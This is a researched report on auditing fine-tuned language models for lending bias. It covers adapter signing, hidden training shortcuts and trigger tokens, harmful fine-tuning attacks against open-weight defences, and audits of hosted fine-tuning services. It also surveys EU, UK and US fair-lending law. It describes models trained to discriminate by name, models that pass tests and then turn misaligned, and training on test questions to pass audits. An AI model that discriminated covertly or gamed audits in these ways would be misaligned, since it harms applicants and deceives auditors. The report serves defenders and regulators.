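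*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the format since March 2025 to sign all of its own models in its public catalogue. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model library, Kaggle, has also adopted the format.

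Hashes have an advantage over statistical checks on weights because they detect changes of any size. If someone merged the mortgage adapter into Gemma and passed the file off as Google's original, it would fail the check just as a completely retrained model would. But harmless changes also make the check fail, so a lender that quantizes a model to save memory can no longer rely on the developer's signature and has to audit and sign the new file itself.

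A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. Google (2025) says the aim is to let users verify that an application runs exactly the model its developers created. The signature is still valid if those developers trained a bias into the model.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, treats the producers and consumers of models separately in its paper on signing. The lender is both, since it consumes a base model and produces an adapter, so it needs a record of how the two are related and what data went into the adapter. Two common formats for such records, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe a model's ancestry. But neither provides cryptographic verification, as Sharif points out in an Internet-Draft (a proposal that has not become a standard). Encryption during a download also protects the file only until it arrives.

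Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to each output, with every statement referring to the one before. The lender could then prove which model version and training data had produced a particular refusal. According to the draft, no system in production does this yet. Even a complete chain would only show where a decision came from, and an auditor would still have to test whether the decision was fair.

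### Who may load an adapter

Lelle writes that people often download adapters from public libraries, merge them and deploy the result after at most a quick sanity check. A lender can prevent this by having its server reject any adapter not on an approved list. The list should identify adapters by hash, because someone can replace a file's contents without changing its name. The person who trains an adapter should not be the only one who can approve it.

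The server should also log which adapter it used for each application. If an adapter later turns out to be biased, the lender can find the affected applications and reconsider them.

Merging an adapter is easier to verify than training one because merging only adds a known product to a known matrix. A second person with the same base model, adapter and software can repeat the merge and should get an identical file. If the two files' hashes differ, someone has to explain why. This check would reveal an extra adapter in the merged file, but not a bias in the approved adapter.

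### How bias can come from the training data

None of these controls would stop a bias that comes from the lender's own records. The most obvious source is past discrimination, which a model will learn if it is trained to reproduce unfair decisions. Details that have nothing to do with credit can also introduce a bias.

Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, added a single date to training texts from one of two classes and fine-tuned a model with a LoRA adapter. When they put a date in all 25,000 test texts, the model assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had contained dates in training. Another model, trained with dates in the other class, assigned 24,488 to that class. The base model had split the texts 14,003 to 10,997. The paper gives the share of altered training texts as 50% in one place and 100% in another, so the true share is unclear.

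Sekhsaria and colleagues added the dates on purpose, but they warn that leftover web markup, templates and metadata can create the same kind of shortcut. For example, a lender's old files might include a code for a branch that served mostly Black applicants and refused most of them. An adapter trained on those files could learn to refuse anyone with that code.

Removing names from the training data would not prevent this. A paired-name audit would not detect it either, because both copies of each application would have the same branch code. The lender should also test what happens when it changes or deletes only the branch code.

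Preference training can make a bias in the data much stronger. It shows a model two answers to the same prompt and teaches it to favour the one an annotator preferred. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used answers signed with a person's name and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured answers signed with women's names and with Black-associated names.

When two answers differed only in the race associated with the name, the one with the Black-associated name won about 67% of the votes. Models with half a billion and 8 billion parameters both signed with Black-associated names about 52% of the time before standard preference training and about 99% of the time after it. This training treats each vote as evidence of quality, so a bias that most annotators share does not average out.

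Ferrara and colleagues corrected for this by adding parameters that estimate how much the annotators favour a given attribute, which removed 81% to 95% of the shift. But the correction works only for attributes the trainer specifies in advance, and by default it preserves any bias the model had before preference training. The experiment shows that a moderate bias in the labels can become an almost absolute one in the model, but it concerned how a model signs its answers, so the same amplification might not occur in loan decisions.

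### Why reviewing examples one by one is not enough

A reviewer would find nothing wrong with any one of those votes, because either answer might reasonably be better. The bias appears only across many votes. Ferrara and colleagues prove that even then, with the votes alone, it is impossible to tell a bias that all annotators share from a real difference in quality.

Before training a model on past loan decisions, a lender should compare approval rates among applicants with similar finances to see whether one group was refused more often. A single refusal may be defensible, so reviewing decisions one by one may not reveal this pattern. The comparison will still miss problems that arise only when the model generalises from the data.

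In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex was appropriate, such as advice on breeding farm animals. They then asked the models about gender equality among people. Another language model judged 0.6% to 3.4% of the answers to be misaligned before fine-tuning and 29.2% to 51.1% afterwards.

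A filter for sexist examples would have removed nothing. The models had applied a reasonable rule in the wrong setting. Bakman and colleagues found that the training and test questions had similar representations inside the models, so training shifted both in similar ways. The representations were similar partly because the researchers had written the two sets of questions to resemble each other.

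They also found a weaker form of the effect in Dolly, a popular public dataset. They picked out 391 examples that asked for a choice between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. When asked which kinds of job applicant to avoid, models trained on these examples gave more misaligned answers than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

General safety tests hardly detected the problem, and general safety data did not reliably fix it. In a parallel experiment on privacy, misalignment remained high even after Bakman and colleagues added 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples. Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment back to about its original level. A lender could include examples of equal treatment in lending, but it would have to know beforehand which situations to cover.

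The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists for other users were added to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

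They suggest that the first set alone doesn't establish whether the German goes with the number task or with the name, and that a model trained only on that set tends to link the German to the task. The ordinary lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Training for longer on the first set alone did not have this effect.

Another experiment used harmful behaviour as the trait instead of German. Mixing in clean examples raised the model's misalignment rate from 6.7% to 15.7% under a particular system prompt, but did not change it under a normal prompt. Clarke and colleagues did not test discrimination, but their results show that a team could fine-tune a model on a suspicious file, find nothing wrong, and then get a different result after adding the file to a larger dataset.

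The source of the data matters too, because developers often train one model on text from another. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used a misaligned "teacher" model and harmless prompts to train other models. Those models became misaligned even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only scored it, so reading that text would not be enough to find the cause. A lender should therefore record which model generated or scored its training data, and audit that model.

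### Auditing again after every change

These results show that a model's behaviour is hard to predict from its training data, so the lender has to test the trained model. It should repeat the paired-name audit whenever it changes the base model, the training data, the adapter, the numerical precision or the system prompt. The audit should test the system as applicants will encounter it, including any rules that assign applications to adapters.

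Passing an audit doesn't guarantee that a model will stay fair after further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models that behaved well in tests but became misaligned after a single harmless training step. The researchers trained these models to be fragile and do not claim that ordinary models behave this way, but they prove that tests of a model's outputs cannot rule out this fragility.

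They also point out that a developer can train a model on the test questions, so that it passes without being safe. A lender that reuses matched applications across audits should keep them out of its training data and add new ones to each audit.

### How much risk the small footprint adds

The mortgage adapter's small size of 5,888 parameters adds less risk than one might expect, because anyone who can train those parameters already has the full weights and can train many more.

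Prompts can also make Gemma discriminate without any training. In the strongest run of Tripathy and Buckmann's prompt search, approval rates were 37.6% for White-associated names and 10.0% for Black-associated names, compared with 19.6% and 17.8% in the weakest.

A prompt is easier to inspect than an adapter because anyone can read it. But a filter for racist instructions would probably miss these prompts, which never mention race. A lender should control changes to its system prompt as strictly as changes to its weights.

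The prompts were also less precise than the adapter was meant to be. With the prompts, approval rates for White-associated names ranged from 15.6% to 37.6%, which a lender might notice, whereas the adapter's training penalised any change for those applicants.

An adapter's small size matters most when it is kept separate from the base model. The mortgage adapter takes up about 12 kilobytes and cost very little to train, and an operator could swap it in or out while the base model stays in memory. On a server that applies different adapters to different requests, an auditor could test one adapter while applicants encounter another. The base model's files would still match their signature because nobody had changed them. Security controls designed for model files of many gigabytes therefore also need to cover adapters and the settings that select them.

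Smaller adapters do not necessarily make accidental bias more likely. When Sekhsaria and colleagues added one token to half of the training texts, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points at rank one and 11 at rank 64. With many added tokens, the pattern reversed, and accuracy fell by about 2.5 points at rank one and just over 1 at rank 64. Neither result gives much support for approving small adapters without an audit.

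### Can open weights resist harmful fine-tuning?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot supervise what others do with them. As Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*, this leaves only defences built into the model before release. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each, they looked for the settings that made the model most willing to help with harmful requests without lowering its score on a general ability test by more than 10%.

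Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. They also applied seven defences themselves, with mostly poor results. One defence, Booster, cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack, but it did not withstand the full attack.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences against an attacker who keeps training. The researchers applied each defence to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful answers at three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, although some also made it less capable. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one.

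One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the Zephyr model. But before the attack, the defended Zephyr answered 42.5% of questions correctly on general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues argue that these defences prepare a model for a limited attack, and that nothing enforces the protection once someone trains beyond that limit.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports better results for a newer method called PATCHER. It simulates a long attack, then trains the model to give safe answers even with the attack's changes added to its weights. After full fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, a small Qwen model trained with PATCHER complied with 18.2% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for one given ordinary safety training.

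When the attack used a different dataset, PATCHER lowered the rate only from 76.1% to 71.4%. The paper reports that the defence also remains effective against attacks of different lengths, but Zloczower and colleagues did not include PATCHER in their test. The evidence so far suggests that PATCHER can make some attacks much harder but is not enough on its own to make a model safe to release.

Developers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the pretraining data, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training against medical text at intervals during pretraining. At one billion parameters, restoring the model's performance on medical text took an attacker over 20 times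 as much of that text as it did after filtering alone.

None of these five studies tested whether a defence can stop a model from learning to treat groups differently in its decisions. There is good reason to doubt that the results would carry over, because most of the defences are designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests, and the mortgage training contains no such requests. A defence that made decisions on ordinary forms hard to learn would also hinder legitimate training for lenders.

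Filtering would also be difficult, because a model can learn which names people associate with which groups from news, fiction and biographies, and a developer could hardly remove all of these. Filtering might weaken an existing link between race and credit risk, but fine-tuning could still teach the model that link.

### Hosted fine-tuning services

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service have more control because they run the training on data the customer uploads. They can examine that data and compare the model before and after training. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that current checks include filtering the uploaded data, testing the finished model and moderating its use.

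Egler and colleagues gave these materials to an AI agent, which could read the dataset, query both models and run safety tests. They had it audit eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each. Every example in the harmful datasets looked harmless on its own. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected 23.1% when it could only read the dataset and 1.4% when it could only query the models.

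The overall figure is less certain than it sounds, because the 1% rate reflects one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. When Egler and colleagues set the threshold high enough to avoid that false alarm, the detection rate with all the tools fell to 6.2%. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and a newer one might do better.

None of the eight attacks trained a model to discriminate in decisions such as lending. A dataset with many loan refusals might come from a biased lender or a strict one, and a general safety test would not distinguish them. But a provider that knows a customer will use the model for lending could run a paired-name audit before releasing the model. It could also check whether similar applicants get similar decisions in the customer's training examples.

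The customer gives up some control in return. It never receives the model, so it usually cannot check the model's hash or compare the weights before and after an update. It has to rely on the provider to announce changes, and should repeat its own audit regularly in case the provider does not.

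## What the law asks of those who modify and use a model

Suppose a lender downloads Gemma, hires a contractor to fine-tune it on mortgage applications and uses the result without auditing it. The contractor's adapter has 5,888 parameters and makes the model refuse applicants with Black-associated names. In the EU, the UK and the US, the lender would bear most of the legal responsibility, and the adapter's size would make little difference. The contractor's legal position is less certain, as is what a refused applicant would have to prove.

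### The EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including evaluating people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores. A model used to decide mortgage applications would almost certainly count as high-risk.

Most of these duties fall on the system's provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The lender would probably be the provider here, because it commissioned the system for its own use. If the contractor had sold a finished underwriting tool under its own brand, the contractor would be the provider and the lender would be a deployer, with fewer duties.

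The lender could be a provider even if nobody had trained anything. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system and a prompt template to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose, even though it made no technical changes.

Fine-tuning matters more if the lender starts with a credit system that its vendor has already assessed under the Act. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to such a system becomes its new provider and must assess it again. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial, however few weights it changes, if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose.

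The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this definition in June 2026. Schnurr suggests the guidelines could treat a significant change in bias as a sign that compliance is affected, which would clearly cover the mortgage adapter. It is harder to decide whether this would also cover a firm that retrains its model every year on recent applications and finds that the model's relative performance across groups has changed slightly.

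Under Article 10, one of two high-risk requirements that bear directly on the lender's case, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases and take appropriate measures against them. Checking only the data might have missed the mortgage adapter's bias, which came from the training loss rather than the matched applications, so the lender would also have to test the trained model.

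Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against outsiders who tamper with training data or pre-trained components. That would cover an outsider who slipped an adapter into the lender's files. But the Act describes such attackers as unauthorised third parties, and the lender had authorised the contractor. The lender would have to catch the bias the contractor installed through its general duties to manage risks and test the system.

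None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already in use by its date can remain exempt until its design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether adding a new adapter would count as a significant change.

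The lender has other duties in the meantime. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits racial discrimination in services offered to the public, including unjustified practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences and generally lets the people affected ask for human review.

Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the EU's AI Act, lets providers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. A lender might need such data to compare refusal rates among its real customers, but a paired-name audit with invented applicants does not need it.

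### Does the contractor become a model provider?

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained the models. Google has these duties for Gemma. The contractor would take on similar duties only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

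The European Commission uses training compute as an indication of such a change. According to its *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. The July 2025 guidelines behind this test are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

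A standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. Tripathy and Buckmann report that Google trained Gemma on 12 trillion tokens. Their own training run processed about a million.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of Gemma | 6 × 12 billion × 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
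| Threshold for a modifier | One third of the original training | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Training the mortgage adapter | 6 × 12 billion × 1 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ |

By the formula, the compute used to train the adapter is below the threshold by a factor of four million. The actual amount is even lower, because the formula assumes that training updates every weight. To reach the threshold, the contractor would have to train on about four trillion tokens, or 40 billion mortgage forms of a hundred tokens each.

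When a modifier cannot estimate the compute used to train the original model, the guidelines set fixed thresholds. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 460,000 times the compute used to train the adapter.

The compute test reasonably spares small developers from documenting a model they barely changed, but it can't identify discrimination, since a model can refuse one group of applicants without gaining any general ability. The lender's duties under the high-risk rules don't depend on compute. Once those rules apply, the contractor would also have to agree in writing with the lender on what information and technical help it will provide, because it supplies part of a high-risk system.

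### The UK

In the UK, the most direct prohibition is in the Equality Act 2010. A lender must not treat an applicant less favourably because of race, and it cannot justify direct racial discrimination as profitable or well meant. A rule that applies to everyone but puts one racial group at a disadvantage is also unlawful unless the lender can justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

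If the model rejects applicants because their names suggest they are Black, those applicants would have a strong case for direct discrimination, even if the lender did not know what the adapter did. The lender could argue that the model reacted to something else the names suggest, such as social class, which the Act does not protect. The applicants might then have to rely on the rule's unequal effect on Black applicants. The contractor could also be liable if it knowingly helped the lender discriminate.

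In 2022, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority published DP5/22, a discussion paper on how financial firms manage AI. Tripathy and Buckmann cite it for the principles that AI should be "appropriately transparent and explainable" and that firms should consider fairness when they use it. A discussion paper creates no duties, and the regulators' 2023 summary of the responses, FS2/23, contained no policy proposals.

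The PRA's statement on model risk, SS1/23, is more concrete. Since May 2024, the PRA has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to keep an inventory of all their models and have them independently validated. This includes models from outside suppliers, so such a bank should list the fine-tuned Gemma and have it validated.

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether some groups get worse outcomes than others. In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones such as the Duty. A paired-name audit would be one way for the lender to meet the Duty, but the FCA has not set a maximum approval gap.

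### The US

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, where a lender treats someone differently because of race, and disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others without a legitimate business reason. This distinction became more important in 2026.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits racial discrimination in any part of a credit transaction. For almost 50 years, the regulation implementing it also allowed claims based on unequal effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that now writes the regulation, stopped allowing these claims in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

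The new rule still prohibits neutral criteria that stand in for race if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm a group. A name is such a stand-in, and the contractor deliberately trained the adapter to respond to it. The rule does not specify what happens if the contractor had this intent but the lender did not know about it. ECOA applies to creditors, so it may not cover a contractor that takes no part in credit decisions.

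Mortgage applicants can also bring claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that this law allows claims based on unequal effects, and the CFPB acknowledges that decision in its explanation of the new rule. The table shows how the two laws apply to three versions of the lender's case.

| Why the model refuses applicants | ECOA under the 2026 rule | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
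| The contractor trained it to react to Black-associated names | Prohibited, though the lender may dispute that it had the intention | Prohibited |
| It learned to react to names from past decisions, and nobody noticed | Unclear without evidence of intention | Applicants can at least base a claim on the effects |
| It learned to refuse a branch code that mostly Black applicants have | Allowed unless someone used the code as a stand-in for race | Applicants can base a claim on the effects |

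It is uncertain whether the new rule will last. The CFPB argues that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and, unlike the Fair Housing Act, contains no language about effects. Opponents of the rule cite a 1976 Senate report which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many critics argued that claims based on effects matter more as lenders adopt AI. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows such claims.

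The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued to challenge the rule on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second such challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Federal enforcement has also narrowed. According to Venable, the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing claims based on unequal effects.

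If the contractor in the lender's case had kept its training code, the code would be direct evidence of intent, because the loss rewards the model for refusing applicants with Black-associated names. If only a merged checkpoint survived, a paired-name audit could show that the name changed the decisions, but not that anyone intended this. Good training records therefore protect an honest lender, as well as helping to expose a dishonest contractor.

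The CFPB kept a comment saying that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively", but a lender can't assume this about a language model that reads names. Lenders have a reason to check, because the regulation generally keeps the results of a voluntary self-test confidential if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. An audit with invented applicants would probably qualify as a self-test.

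ECOA also entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. The mortgage model produces only an A or a B, so the lender would have to find the reasons some other way. If the lender cited an applicant's income when the applicant's name had caused the refusal, the explanation would be false.

### Should regulators test the inside of a model?

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that auditing a model's outputs is not enough and propose "dual-layer testing", which also examines its internal representations. Regulators could require vendors to show that steering a model along the average difference between two groups does not systematically change its decisions.

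The best argument for this is that Gemma passed an ordinary audit and still discriminated under some prompts that never mentioned race. A test that revealed this weakness beforehand could help a lender choose a base model. Such a test would add less for the contractor's adapter, whose bias already shows in the outputs.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as failure. Tripathy and Buckmann used pushes of 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups. A push of ordinary size would roughly reproduce the effect of changing the name, a test Gemma had already passed. A very large push might change the decisions of almost any model that can distinguish the groups. No regulator has specified how strong a push a model should withstand while remaining fair, and the study provides no basis for choosing a threshold.

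The standard would also have to specify the layer, because the sensitive layers differ between models, and whether a model such as Llama, which gave no reliable answers when steered, passes or fails. A fair test would need a comparison with pushes of equal length unrelated to race. Vendors might also train their models to pass at the specified layer without making them harder to bias in other ways.

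It is also unknown whether the test predicts harm. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open for future research whether models with a stronger latent bias are easier to turn against a group by prompting or fine-tuning. They also warn that removing demographic information from a model could make it worse at legitimate tasks. Until someone has compared many models, a steering test is better suited to research and to choosing between models than to setting a legal pass mark.

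### Should models have to resist prompts and fine-tuning?

The other proposal would require a model to stay fair under adversarial prompts, fine-tuning and changes to its architecture. Equal treatment in a single audit offers little assurance if a new system prompt can undo it, and a lender may change its prompt many times a year.

Testing with prompts is feasible, but one search can give a misleading result. The gaps in Tripathy and Buckmann's four searches varied so much that a regulator running only one could have concluded either that Gemma was fairly robust or that it was easy to bias. A usable standard would have to specify the number of searches, the computing budget and the largest acceptable gap.

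Resistance to fine-tuning is a much harder requirement to meet, because existing defences mostly fail under continued training. Taken literally, this requirement could stop developers from releasing open weights at all.

The requirement makes more sense for the lender's finished system, where the lender can control who changes the weights and prompts. A regulator could require the lender to approve every adapter, repeat the audit after each change and keep the records. This would make it harder to use a biased copy of Gemma for real mortgage decisions unnoticed, though it would not stop someone from training one elsewhere.
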